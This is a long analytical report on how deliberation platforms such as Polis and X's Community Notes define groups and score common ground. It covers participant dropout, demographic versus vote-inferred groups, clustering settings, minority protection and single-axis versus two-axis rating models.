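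In their first session, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer, and a tenth cast no more than one. The median was 28 votes in about four minutes. A quarter of participants left within 49 seconds. Some people who cast too few votes to meet the seven-vote threshold may have reached it later. But if they came back at the overall rate of 8.5 percent, and everyone who came back reached the threshold, about 23 percent of participants would still have fallen short.

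That estimate may not describe a typical conversation, because Gelauff pooled participants from all the conversations and Aufstehen alone supplied about 29 percent of the participants. It may also count some people twice, because Polis identifies people by a browser cookie. Someone who starts on a phone and finishes on a laptop counts as two participants, one of whom may seem to have dropped out.

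Individual conversations show losses of a similar order.

| Conversation | How people came | Participants | Placed in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Taiwan | Open call with targeted invitations | Close to 2,000 | 1,238 (a little over 60 percent) |
| Klimarat, five conversations together | Open call with national publicity | 11,137, counting people once per conversation | 9,228 (83 percent) |
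| Campaign data, Demos | Paid quota sample | 997 | 916 (92 percent) |

The higher share in Britain may be partly due to the payment and to the request that participants vote on every statement. But that share is based only on the 997 people who returned to the survey site. The 916 are 75 percent of all 1,215 people who took part, which is no better than Gelauff's pooled figure. A paid sample can therefore lose about as many people as an open one, though its organisers know something about those they lose.

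The losses matter because the GAC uses only the votes of people in groups, so someone who casts five votes and leaves has no influence on it. If the people who leave early vote like those who stay, the score will be less precise but otherwise unaffected. If they are mostly people with mild opinions, the remaining members of each group will be more committed than the full group would have been, and a compromise could score lower than it should. No published data show which is more common. In open conversations, the only record of someone who leaves early is usually a few votes, without demographic data.

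Among participants who stay, some influence the ranking much more than others. In Gelauff's data, a tenth of participants cast at least 136 votes in their first session, nearly five times the median, so each of them affects the scores of nearly five times as many statements. Recruiting by quota doesn't equalize this influence, even though each recruit counts only once toward the quota.

The number of statements may affect this imbalance. Gelauff distinguishes conversations in which people typically voted on most of the available statements from those in which they saw only a small part. The median participant voted on 93 percent of the statements in the first session of the former and 15 percent in the latter, though the time spent was the same, a little under four minutes. Across all conversations, those with 10 percent more statements had only about 2 percent more votes per person. Conveners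 chose these conditions themselves, so the figures don't prove that a shorter list keeps people voting. If it does, the groups voting on different statements would be more alike, but participants would have less room to add their own proposals.

A convener who uses quotas could check whether they still hold among the people who end up in groups and among those who voted on each high-ranking statement. Demos was able to do this because it had linked every vote to a demographic survey. Smith and colleagues give the age and class profile of the groups, but not of the 81 people in their sample whom Polis left out.

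## How do groups inferred from votes differ from demographic and partisan groups?

The same votes can produce different bridging outcomes depending on what defines a group. Suppose 500 members of party L and 500 members of party R take part in a Polis conversation, and the algorithm finds two opinion clusters, each with 250 people from each party. Everyone in L agrees with a certain statement, and so do half of R, spread evenly over the two clusters. In each cluster, 250 people from L and 125 from R agree, so the agreement rate is 0.75. The rate is 1.00 in party L and 0.50 in party R. The lowest agreement in any group is 0.75 if the groups are clusters, but 0.50 if they are parties.

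A second statement has the support of 72 percent of each party and each cluster.

| | Max-min, clusters | Max-min, parties | GAC, clusters | GAC, parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Second statement | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

On both scores, the first statement wins if the groups are clusters and the second wins if they are parties.

The reversal happens because a cluster's agreement rate is an average of the party rates, weighted by each party's share of the cluster. If a share q of a cluster comes from L, its agreement rate on the first statement is 0.5 + 0.5q. Clusters that are 80% and 20% L, with the rest from R, would have rates of 0.90 and 0.60. The lowest rate falls to 0.50 only when one cluster consists entirely of R. Party rates are likewise weighted averages of cluster rates, so a statement that splits the clusters can look like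 common ground between the parties. How much the choice of groups matters in practice depends on how closely clusters follow traits such as party.

### How closely clusters follow known traits

Demos linked each participant's votes in its conversation about political campaigning to a demographic survey, so the vote-based groups can be compared with demographic ones. Polis sorted the participants into three clusters, which Smith and colleagues named "the regulators", "the undecideds" and "the wary".

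| Cluster | Share of participants | How it voted | Traits that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 38% | For stricter rules; only 10% thought the current rules worked well | Remain over Leave by 48% to 34%; 65% middle class, against 55% overall |
| Undecideds | 18% | Passed on 30% of votes, against 11% in each of the other clusters | 52% aged 16 to 34, against 32% overall |
| Wary | 35% | Distrustful of politicians and regulators; 81% did not trust regulators to be unbiased | Leave over Remain by 47% to 30%; 57% working class, against 45% overall |

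Each cluster leans towards certain traits, but none is close to being a demographic group. After weighting, about 39 percent of the sample had voted Remain. The published shares imply that a little under half of these people were in the pro-regulation cluster and about a quarter were among the wary. The undecided cluster was mostly young, yet only about three in ten young participants belonged to it. (Demos had also recruited younger people first, so age and time of arrival are hard to separate.)

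These leanings are weak enough that a statement's score can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from the clusters or the referendum groups. Among people who voted in the referendum, Remain voters made up 59 percent of the pro-regulation cluster and 39 percent of the wary cluster. If every Remain voter and half of the Leave voters in each cluster agreed with a statement, the agreement rates would be 0.79 and 0.69 for the clusters, and 1.00 and 0.50 for the referendum groups. But a Leave voter in the pro-regulation cluster probably votes more like that cluster than like Leave voters elsewhere, so the gap for a given statement could be larger or smaller.

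Clusters based on survey answers show the same mixture. *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (2023) grouped people by their opinions and compared the clusters on 13 traits. Two clusters leaned Republican, the others leaned Democratic, and one was predominantly Black and Hispanic, but every cluster mixed demographic groups. The paper concludes that groups should be based on opinions rather than demographic traits alone. If clusters are mixed, however, agreement across them can't establish agreement across parties or races.

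### Guidelines tested on demographic groups

Konya and colleagues specified their groups in advance in the American dialogues on AI assistants because they wanted policies with support across known demographic divides. They ran the process three times, once each on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each run took about two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000.

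In the first dialogue of each run, 200 to 300 people learned about the issue, wrote proposals and voted on one another's answers. The organisers ranked the answers by max-min agreement across the demographic groups and used GPT-4 to turn the highest-ranked ones into policy clauses. It typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, from which the organisers selected 7 to 15. Experts revised the draft, the organisers gathered criticism from the public in a second dialogue, and about 1,000 new participants then voted on the final text.

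Overall support was 75 percent for the medical guidelines, 81 percent for those on wars and conflicts, and 78 percent for those on vaccines. Support in the least supportive group ranged from 70 to 75 percent across the three policies. The organisers had included vaccines as a hard case because Americans are politically divided over them. Even so, at least 72 percent of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans supported each policy.

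That is good evidence of support across the traits the organisers chose, and readers can check it against divisions they already know. It is weaker evidence that no opinion group was left out. If the 22 percent who did not support the vaccine guidelines shared a deep distrust of medical authorities and were spread evenly over every age, religion and party, each demographic group would still have shown 78 percent support. A cluster made up of only these people would have shown none. Support was lower among Republicans, so the non-supporters were not spread quite evenly, but the demographic figures can't show whether they formed a bloc. Konya and colleagues mention groups inferred from votes as an alternative to the ones they used.

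The number of groups also affects the lowest figure. Suppose true support is 78 percent in every group, and an organiser measures it in 20 groups of 50 people. The lowest result would average about 67 percent because of chance alone. Adding small groups to a max-min score therefore makes every statement look more divisive than it is, and the group with the lowest figure may be lowest only because of sampling error.

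### Three national groups of peacebuilders

In the dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, the groups also determined how the organisers ran the process. Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, from April to July 2024. They first held a separate dialogue for each of the three groups, in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic, to learn what its members valued and which actions they considered unacceptable. Israeli Jews went first because the organisers thought the more powerful side should be the one to take part without the reassurance of seeing the other groups' results. About 120 people then joined a shared dialogue in three languages.

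Inferred groups do not exist until people have voted, so they cannot help an organiser who needs to know the sides beforehand, for example to hold separate meetings, provide translation or have each side review the questions.

The organisers expected unequal numbers from the three groups and did not want to turn anyone away to balance them, so they chose measures that give each group equal influence regardless of size. One was max-min agreement. For another, they scored each participant's ranking of the statements, with one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, then averaged the scores within each group before averaging across groups.

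Participants voted on every final statement, so these results did not rely on predicted votes. At least 90 percent of each group supported all five demands to world leaders, including an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. The lowest figure for any of the ten published statements was 84 percent, for a call to end the occupation and settlement expansion. That call is concrete and contested, so the dialogues found agreement on more than platitudes.

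The weakness is that the group names can mislead. The participants were all peacebuilders, and the joint letter from the process describes them that way, but a reader could easily mistake agreement between these groups for agreement between the two peoples. Polis labels its clusters with letters, which avoids that risk, but a convener who names the clusters may reintroduce it.

### What inferred groups can offer

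Polis clusters participants by their votes, so they don't have to state their religion, party or nationality. This matters most where such information could put people in danger. In the peacebuilder dialogues, the need to keep participants anonymous limited which traits the organisers could ask about, and they published no separate voting figures for each side. Clustering doesn't fully remove the privacy problem, because a long record of someone's votes on political statements is itself sensitive and may be enough to guess their party.

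Inferred groups also reflect how opinion divides on the particular issue. Party might be a poor guide to opinions about ride-hailing or data protection, so a convener who defines groups by party may be measuring agreement across a divide that hardly exists on that issue. One Demos cluster consisted of young and undecided participants who often passed, a group few conveners would have thought of in advance. Members of the wary cluster distrusted both the politicians whom new rules would restrain and the regulators who would enforce them. Smith and colleagues might have missed that combination if they had only compared Remain with Leave.

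But an algorithm can separate people by a difference that has little to do with common ground. Ovadya and Thorburn list as an open problem how to distinguish divides that matter for bridging, such as deep political ones, from harmless ones, such as that between librarians and people who like fishing. The undecided cluster in Britain is a borderline case, because its members differed from the others partly in how often they passed. Since they passed on 30 percent of their votes, their agreement could not average more than 70 percent. Passing could therefore lower a statement's score almost as much as opposition from a substantial minority. A statement with 0.90 agreement in each of the other two clusters and 0.70 in this one would have a GAC of 0.57, compared with 0.81 if those two clusters were the only groups.

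A convener may want that result, reasoning that unsure people have not yet consented to anything. But it is still a decision about whose doubts should count, and using clustering means making that decision without anyone having discussed it.

Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, makes a more basic criticism. Connor, an anthropologist at Leiden University, examined media coverage of Polis, its developers' public statements and open conversation data. She argues that Polis groups people by voting pattern alone, whatever the statements mean, and that it separates opinions from the people and the material conflicts they come from. She warns that adding language models to the process would produce "illusions of consensus". Her starting point is a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told her that the statements had no substantive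 connection with one another, yet Polis identified consensus among them. (The association was also worried about data protection, because Polis is American.)

Arithmetic supports part of his complaint. If 80 percent of a group agrees with each of two statements, as few as 60 percent may agree with both. With five such statements, nobody may agree with all five. A list of high-scoring statements is therefore not a programme that the participants have accepted. Defining the groups in advance would not solve this, since most members of a party or nationality can also agree with each statement while few agree with all of them. The American dialogues dealt with this by asking participants to vote on each policy as a whole as well as on its clauses.

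Connor's criticism that the consensus is generic applies mainly to statements written by a language model. In one experiment, the developers of Polis asked Anthropic's Claude to write statements likely to win consensus, using a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude wrote about a safe and thriving community. Connor contrasts this with the residents' own popular statements, which were specific. Residents wanted a fibre option for internet access (214 agreed, 7 disagreed) and wanted officials connected to a project to abstain from voting on it (509 agreed, 23 disagreed).

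Other evidence also suggests that statements do not win support from both sides by being vague. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored Polis statements by max-min agreement across two inferred groups. Highly ambiguous statements did not bridge the groups. In a separate set of discussions, such statements failed to attract initial opponents and made initial supporters less enthusiastic. Platitudes may still score well, however, because a statement can be bland without being ambiguous.

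Connor's point about separating opinions from people is harder to answer. A cluster's members don't know one another and have nobody to speak for them, and the convener may not know who they are. In Taiwan's Uber conversation, for example, nobody could tell from the votes how many of the opponents drove taxis for a living. Conveners sometimes try to recover this information. In a New Zealand conversation on biodiversity, Connor found the moderator's statement "I am 55 years or older". A demographic survey like the one in Britain does this more thoroughly and lets a convener describe the clusters without changing how Polis forms them.

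### What stipulated groups can offer

Groups defined in advance are easier to understand than clusters inferred from votes. "Republicans" means much the same to participants, the convener and readers of the results, but a cluster needs interpretation. Smith and colleagues had to combine the Polis report with a full export of the votes and the demographic survey to describe their clusters. Other analysts might have chosen different names, and "the wary" sounds more sympathetic than "the anti-regulation group".

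Stipulated groups also make it easier to compare results over time. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) separately clustered answers from 2020 and 2021 surveys on the police budget in Austin, Texas. The two sets of clusters had some parallels, but the paper calls it unrealistic to expect clusters to match from year to year, because both the survey and society had changed. If a statement's lowest agreement across clusters rises from 0.50 to 0.70 between two conversations, people may have moved closer together, or the algorithm may have drawn the groups differently. Using parties as the groups largely rules out the second explanation, although people do change party, and new recruits may hold different opinions.

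A convener can also compare fixed groups with population figures, such as the number of voters registered with a party or residents over 65, to see whether the sample has too few people from a group. No such figures exist for the wary, so Demos could estimate that they made up 35 percent only because it had weighted its sample to match the population.

The protection of small minorities may be the most important reason to fix groups in advance. If a share a of all participants agrees with a statement, agreement in a group that makes up a share w of them can't be lower than

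1 − (1 − a)/w

or zero, whichever is higher. With 90 percent support overall, a group containing half of the participants must have at least 80 percent agreement. A group containing a tenth of them could reject the statement unanimously. Overwhelming support therefore guarantees nothing about a group of that size, and the convener has to look at its votes separately.

A clustering algorithm may never separate a minority group from the other participants. The variance between two camps is p(1 − p)d², where p is one camp's share of participants and d is the distance between the camps. A camp with a tenth of the participants therefore has to be about 1.7 times as far from everyone else as two equal camps are from each other to produce the same variance. If the minority agrees with its neighbours on most subjects but differs on one it cares greatly about, clustering will probably place its members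 in larger groups, where averaging hides their objections.

Ovadya and Thorburn describe a case where this would be harmful. Some people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, so a statement expressing that prejudice could bridge left and right. If the convener defines the minority as its own group, its members can prevent the statement from scoring well. Palestinian citizens of Israel had this kind of protection as the third group in the peacebuilder dialogues.

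But the convener has to know which minority needs protecting, and could overlook one or deliberately leave it out. Participants may also reject the category. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* examines justified representation, a safeguard that needs no personal data. Suppose the convener selects k statements from a conversation with n participants. Whenever at least n/k people approve of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of a selected statement. With 1,000 participants and ten selected statements, this rule applies to any 100 people who approve of the same statement, even if no one has identified them as a group.

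The guarantee is modest. It is met if just one of those 100 people approves of one selected statement, and it doesn't cover a minority of 50. It also applies to the selection as a whole, so a statement may be selected because it represents one group, even if everyone else dislikes it. Justified representation can therefore help give minorities a voice in the results, but it can't replace a bridging score as a test of common ground.

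Algorithms affect the result even when the groups are stipulated. Remesh, for example, predicts votes, and errors in those predictions affect each group's agreement rate. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested prediction methods on data that included four consultations with almost 90,000 participants and 22 languages. They compared the predicted and actual approval of each statement in each group, and measured distortion as the largest error in any group. The groups can be defined by protected traits such as age or by the votes themselves.

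Lequeu and colleagues use an invented case to show why average accuracy is not enough. Group A supports one proposal and opposes another, and group B has the opposite preferences. A model that predicts 50 percent support for both proposals in both groups is equally inaccurate for A and B, so an ordinary fairness check finds no disparity, even though the predictions no longer show that the groups disagree. In their experiments, methods with similar accuracy could differ substantially in how well they preserved such disagreements. They recommend checking both clusters and demographic groups, since a method may represent one kind faithfully and distort the other.

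## How much do the inferred groups depend on the clustering settings?

The groups Polis finds depend on settings that participants and readers of the report rarely see. These settings determine how much of the vote information the map keeps, how many groups the algorithm can return, and its starting point. Changing a setting can change the groups, and therefore the bridging outcome, even when the votes stay the same.

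### The settings in Polis

Polis reduces the vote matrix to two dimensions before it looks for groups. In Taiwan's Uber conversation, the discarded dimensions held nearly three-quarters of the variance. Much of that may have been noise, but this step can also discard a real dispute. Suppose the invented town votes on 20 divisive statements about ride-hailing apps, 15 about bus subsidies and 10 about cycle lanes. The residents split evenly on apps and on buses, a fifth of them oppose cycle lanes, and their views on the three subjects are unrelated. The two axes represent apps and buses. The opponents of cycle lanes are scattered evenly over the map, so every group agrees with the cycle-lane proposals at a rate of 0.80, however many groups there are.

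Polis next sorts the points on the map into as many as 100 small clusters. Small and colleagues say these clusters mainly reduce the data needed to update the display. Polis then runs k-means on the clusters once for each permitted number of groups. The smallest permitted number is two, and the largest rises by one for every twelve points until it reaches five. It reached five in every conversation that Gelauff analysed. Polis cannot choose a single group, even if the participants broadly agree.

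To choose among the permitted numbers, Polis uses the silhouette coefficient. For one point it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other points in the same group, and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The average over all points can be at most 1, and Polis favours the number of groups for which it is highest.

A small change in the votes can change this choice. In the town with equal numbers from A and B, if the camps on apps are 2 units apart and the camps on buses are 1.5 units apart, the four combinations of views form the corners of a rectangle. Let w be the average distance between two people in the same corner. If we measure the distances between corners from their centres, the average silhouette is 1 − w/1.5 for four groups and 1 − (w + 1.5)/4.5 for two groups divided over apps. Four groups score better only when w is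 below 0.75. If the residents in each corner voted a little less alike, enough to push w above 0.75, Polis would switch from four groups to two. The GAC of the fares statement, which 95 percent of A and 30 percent of B support, would then rise from 0.08 to 0.285.

Polis repeats the whole calculation as votes arrive. To keep the displayed number of groups from changing too often, it adopts a new number only after four calculations in a row have produced it. If voting ends after only three such calculations, the old number stays in the report.

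Each calculation also starts from the axes and group centres of the previous one. This saves computing time, but k-means can stop at different groupings depending on where it starts. With two groups, k-means could divide the town's residents over apps, which puts each corner 0.75 units from its group's centre, or over buses, which puts each corner 1 unit away. The division over apps is tighter, but k-means would stay at either one if it started there, because every corner is already closer to its own group's centre than to the other. An early division could therefore persist after a better one becomes available. Under the division over buses, each group contains equal numbers from A and B, both groups agree with the fares statement at a rate of 0.625, and the statement's GAC is 0.39.

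Moderation also affects the map. When a moderator rejects a statement, Polis sets all votes on it to zero in the next calculation, so the statement no longer separates participants. Polis does the same to statements the convener has marked as background questions, such as those about age, and to statements nobody has reviewed if the convener has chosen strict moderation.

When the camps are equal in size, the dispute with more divisive statements forms the main axis. In the town, the dispute over apps has 20 such statements and the dispute over buses has 15, so apps form the main axis. If a moderator rejects eight of the app statements as repetitive, only 12 remain and buses form the main axis instead. Leaving the repetitions in would not be neutral either, since it would give one dispute extra weight for being raised more often.

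Small and colleagues also reported a bug in the correction that pushes people with few votes away from the centre of the map. The software counted statements rejected by moderators as ones the participant had voted on. If moderators reject 50 of 100 statements and somebody votes on 25 of the other 50, the correction should multiply their coordinates by √(50/25), or 1.41. With the bug, the factor is about √(100/75), or 1.15. In heavily moderated conversations, the correction almost disappeared. In 2021 the developers planned to fix this in a later release.

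### Clustering the final votes afresh

Starting each calculation from the last one suits a live display because it keeps the map fairly steady while people vote. A convener writing a final report has all the votes and does not need that continuity. To test how much the inherited starting point mattered, Gelauff clustered the final votes from 112 of his 119 conversations again without the results of earlier calculations, keeping the permitted range and the other parameters the same.

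The number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of the 112 conversations. It rose in 33 and fell in 9.

| | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | 85 (74.6%) | 20 (17.5%) | 6 (5.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) | 70 (62.5%) | 15 (13.4%) | 15 (13.4%) | 12 (10.7%) |

The share of conversations with four or five groups tripled under Gelauff's method, from 8 to 24 percent. One possible reason is that Polis can return only two groups when a conversation has just begun, and it switches to a larger number only after that number has scored best four times in a row. Gelauff did not test this explanation. His method removed the inherited axes, the inherited centres and the smoothed choice of group count all at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

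The random position from which Polis starts its first calculation is a less likely cause. Gelauff repeated that step with six different random draws in each of 180 conversations, and the groupings were identical in 97.8 percent of cases.

Gelauff stresses that the recomputed numbers are not necessarily more correct than the reported ones. He would have had to examine each conversation much more closely to say which grouping suited it better. Recomputing might reveal a real subgroup that the running calculation had missed, or split people over differences that mean little.

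Even a good silhouette score does not settle the number of groups, because it measures how compact the groups are on the map, and other reasonable methods can give a different number. *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) ran k-means on simulated data resembling measurements of cells. The silhouette score was highest for two groups, at a fairly high 0.52. Another common criterion, the point where adding groups stops making them much tighter, suggested about four. A variant of k-means with a different distance measure also gave four. The simulated data were not votes, so the example does not show how often Polis would face the same problem.

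Two groupings can have the same number of groups but different members, so the 70 matches do not prove that Polis and the fresh calculation put the same people together. Gelauff tried to reproduce the individual assignments but could not recover them "in any meaningful way". The exported files contain the final state but not the earlier states that led to it, and he ran into several bugs in the software. The exports list each participant's group, so an outsider can recalculate the agreement rates but cannot use the exports to verify that the method would have put those people in those groups.

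This matters because, as Gelauff points out, organisers, journalists and researchers often lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public. Later research can also rely on the groups. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, for example, takes the two groups Polis reported as given, so its finding about ambiguous statements applies to that particular division of the participants.

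Little research exists to guide the choice of settings. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* says that, with very few exceptions, nobody has studied which algorithms deliberation platforms should use. Ovadya and Thorburn treat how best to represent opinion as an open question, and give Polis's two dimensions and limit of two to five groups as an example. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that k-means can find only limited kinds of pattern, but defends it as relatively predictable and easy to interpret. The project is still working on a framework for judging the alternatives.

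### How the number of groups changes the score

Gelauff's recomputation matters for bridging because a statement's GAC is the product of the groups' agreement rates. If every group agrees at a rate of 0.90, the GAC is 0.90 to the power of the number of groups.

| Number of groups | GAC with 0.90 agreement in every group | Agreement needed in every group for a GAC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
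| 3 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

Accepting all statements above a fixed GAC, as Anthropic did in Collective Constitutional AI, therefore sets a stricter standard when there are more groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the statement in the table would pass with two groups and fail with three.

If equal agreement were the only case, a convener could simply lower the threshold as the number of groups rose. But extra groups can also expose differences that an average had hidden. Suppose one group with an agreement rate of r splits into two smaller groups with rates r₁ and r₂. Since r is a weighted average of the two, the lower of them cannot exceed r. Their product cannot exceed the lower one, because neither rate is above 1. So

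r₁ × r₂ ≤ min(r₁, r₂) ≤ r

and the split can never raise the GAC, apart from small effects of the correction in the Polis formula. It lowers the score unless everyone in the original group agrees or nobody does.

However, recalculating the groups may redraw all the boundaries instead of just splitting the old groups, and a score can then rise even though there are more groups. If two equal groups agree with a statement at rates of 1.00 and 0.10, its GAC is 0.10. If the algorithm instead finds three mixed groups, each with a rate of 0.55, the GAC is 0.17. In the 33 conversations where Gelauff found more groups, many scores would probably have fallen, but some could have risen. He compared the numbers of groups but not the rankings of statements, so it is unknown how many statements would have moved into or out of the top ranks.

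### A minority inside a larger group

Suppose 90 percent of group A agrees with a statement. In group B, a tenth of the members all reject it, while the rest accept it at a rate of 0.80. B's overall rate is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, and the GAC is 0.90 × 0.72 ≈ 0.65. That looks like fairly broad support. If the minority were its own group, its agreement rate would be zero, and so would the GAC. (If the minority had 50 members and all of them voted, the correction in the formula would keep the score just above zero, at 0.014.)

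The grouping could also change which of two statements ranks higher. Suppose 80 percent of A and 78 percent of B agree with a second statement, with equal support among the minority in B and the rest of B. With two groups, the second statement's GAC is 0.62, so it ranks below the first. With the minority as a third group, its GAC is 0.49, and it ranks far above the first. Someone who saw only the two-group ranking would choose the first statement, even though the minority in B unanimously rejects it.

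An algorithm should not put every set of objectors in a separate group. Almost every statement has some opponents, and a statement would score zero if its opponents formed their own group. To count as a group, a minority needs to have something in common besides its vote on that statement. Its members might vote alike on a range of other statements, or share a trait such as an occupation. The Computational Democracy Project mentions that groups could be defined by their answers to a hand-picked set of statements. This would let a convener look for a minority that the map had missed, although the convener would then be choosing what defines it.

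Very small groups also produce noisy estimates. A statement with 0.90 agreement in each of two large groups has a GAC of 0.81. If a third group of five people is added and all five agree, the formula estimates their agreement as 6/7, and the GAC falls to 0.69. It falls to 0.58 if one of the five disagrees, and to 0.12 if all five do. In a conversation with 1,000 participants, half a percent of them could therefore veto a statement that 90% of the others support.

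The five people might have little in common. Polis tends to show divisive statements first, so a few early votes can make somebody look more extreme than they are. Small and colleagues warn that the correction for missing votes may then push these people too far from the centre. A small group at the edge of the map could consist partly of people who voted on little besides those divisive statements. The developers also say that Polis handles small numbers poorly and that a conversation needs at least dozens of participants and tens of statements.

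A minimum group size would reduce the noise and prevent a handful of people from blocking a statement. But any minimum leaves some real minorities inside larger groups. With a minimum of 100, the 50 people who reject the statement in B would have no separate effect on its score, even if they voted together on every subject. Gelauff advises conveners to re-cluster the final votes themselves, which would at least show whether such a group appears under other settings. Conveners would still have to decide whether the group's objection should count as a divide.

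## What changes when disagreement is measured on one axis, as in Community Notes?

Community Notes doesn't divide raters into groups. Its software infers a line of disagreement from the ratings and gives every rater and note a position on it. The designers had to choose how many lines to use. According to the documentation quoted in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), they chose one "to avoid overfitting" and expect to add more as the data grow.

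X launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users rate one another's notes on misleading posts as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

All the raters are volunteers. To join, they need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, X said that it admits applicants every week in a "fair and randomized process". But only people who apply can be chosen, so the raters are still a self-selected sample. X publishes nothing about their age, politics or other traits.

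### How the model scores a note

The software counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then looks for the values that best predict the ratings in this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings. The rater's intercept, i_u, measures how generous rater u is, and the note's intercept, i_n, measures how helpful raters find note n regardless of their viewpoint. The latent factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on the axis. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. X publishes notes with a high i_n if they pass further checks, including that f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

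Two invented notes show how the terms divide the work. Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and each rater is at either +1 or −1. Raters at +1 find the first note helpful and raters at −1 find it unhelpful, so

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1
0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0

For the first note, the solution is i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5, so it has a large factor and gets no credit for general helpfulness. Both sides find the second note helpful, so both equations equal 1, which gives i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0. The solutions are the same if 90 of 100 raters are at +1. As with group-aware consensus in Polis, extra votes from one side do not help a note as long as raters' positions don't change.

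If only raters at +1 rate a note, and all of them find it helpful, the ratings establish only that i_n + f_n = 0.5, which many pairs of values satisfy. The software picks the pair with the smallest total penalty. It penalises large values, and penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so f_n comes out five times as large as i_n, with i_n at about 0.08 and f_n at about 0.42. The note therefore gets little credit for one-sided praise. In Polis, a contested statement could look like common ground when the opposing group stayed away. Community Notes has some protection against this, but only if the missing people differ from the others on the axis that the model uses.

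### A second axis of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two axes to find out whether one is enough. They used the public data of June 2026, in which 1.07 million raters gave 212.9 million ratings to 2.33 million notes. The first axis, which they interpret as left versus right, separated raters most strongly on immigration, elections and other partisan subjects. Notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine had the most extreme positions on the second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions.

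Adding axes can always improve a model's fit to the ratings it was built from, so the researchers hid 2 percent of the ratings and tested how well each version predicted them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second axis improved the predictions, but the third hardly did. When the researchers shuffled the rating values at random, a second axis did not improve the predictions, although it still accounted for half of the variance in the notes' positions. An axis can therefore account for much of the variation in a map of the notes without reflecting real disagreement.

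They also tested whether the second axis merely reflected a note's subject. They estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes on those two subjects. The second axis reduced the prediction error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first axis did (0.049 and 0.031). This is good evidence that raters have a second viewpoint that carries over from one subject to another.

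The evidence that the viewpoint is trust in institutions is weaker. The second axis in the transfer test correlated equally weakly with the main fit's first and second axes. Andreou and Sirivianos had no direct data on anyone's politics or trust, and acknowledge that part of the second axis may reflect region or language. No one can fully repeat the work, because X keeps only its latest public release. The comparison that included three axes used a smaller July release of 55.7 million ratings, though a comparison of one and two axes on the June data also favoured two.

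They took notes that barely divide raters on the first axis and have at least 100 ratings, and sorted them into fifths by distance from zero on the second axis. X had published 71.5 percent of the notes in the fifth nearest zero and 11.7 percent of those in the fifth furthest from it.

A two-axis model might still not have published the missing notes. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of rater, trusting and distrusting people on the left and on the right, each at +1 or −1 on both axes.

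| Who rates the note, and how | One-axis fit | Two-axis fit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates it, and all find it helpful | i_n = 0.50, factor 0 | i_n = 0.50, both factors 0 |
| Everyone rates it, and only the left finds it helpful | i_n = 0, factor 0.50 in size | i_n = 0, first factor 0.50 in size |
| Everyone rates it, and only trusting people find it helpful | i_n = 0, factor 0 | i_n = 0, second factor 0.50 |
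| Only trusting people rate it, and all find it helpful | i_n = 0.50, factor 0 | i_n ≈ 0.08, second factor ≈ 0.42 |

In the third row, half of the left and half of the right dislike the note, so its intercept is low in both fits. Andreou and Sirivianos found the same pattern in the real data. With two axes, the average intercept fell from 0.80 in the nearest fifth to 0.56 in the furthest. With one axis, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58. Under X's current rule, both versions would leave most of these notes unpublished.

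Fitting a single axis hides why a note scored low. A note that trusting people of both parties support looks the same as one that people of every kind find mediocre. Andreou and Sirivianos say that some of the unpublished notes may simply be less helpful, and they leave open whether X should publish any of them. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either would be more permissive. Accepting either could also admit notes that unite people across the trust divide but split left from right. X now publishes 0.45 percent of those notes.

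The last row is more worrying because the number of axes changes the decision. Both left and right approve of the note, so the one-axis fit treats it as common ground. But the two-axis fit gives it little credit because all of its raters trust institutions. This result follows from the formula and the simplified raters, and how often it happens on X is unknown.

### Thirteen countries and four elections

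X developed Community Notes in the United States, where much of politics divides between left and right, but other countries might divide differently. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined the axis in 13 countries, including Japan, Brazil, Poland and Israel. They estimated the political positions of X accounts from the members of parliament each account followed, and used a survey of experts to relate these positions to left and right. They then tested whether an account's position predicted if the notes on its posts would fall above or below zero on the Community Notes axis.

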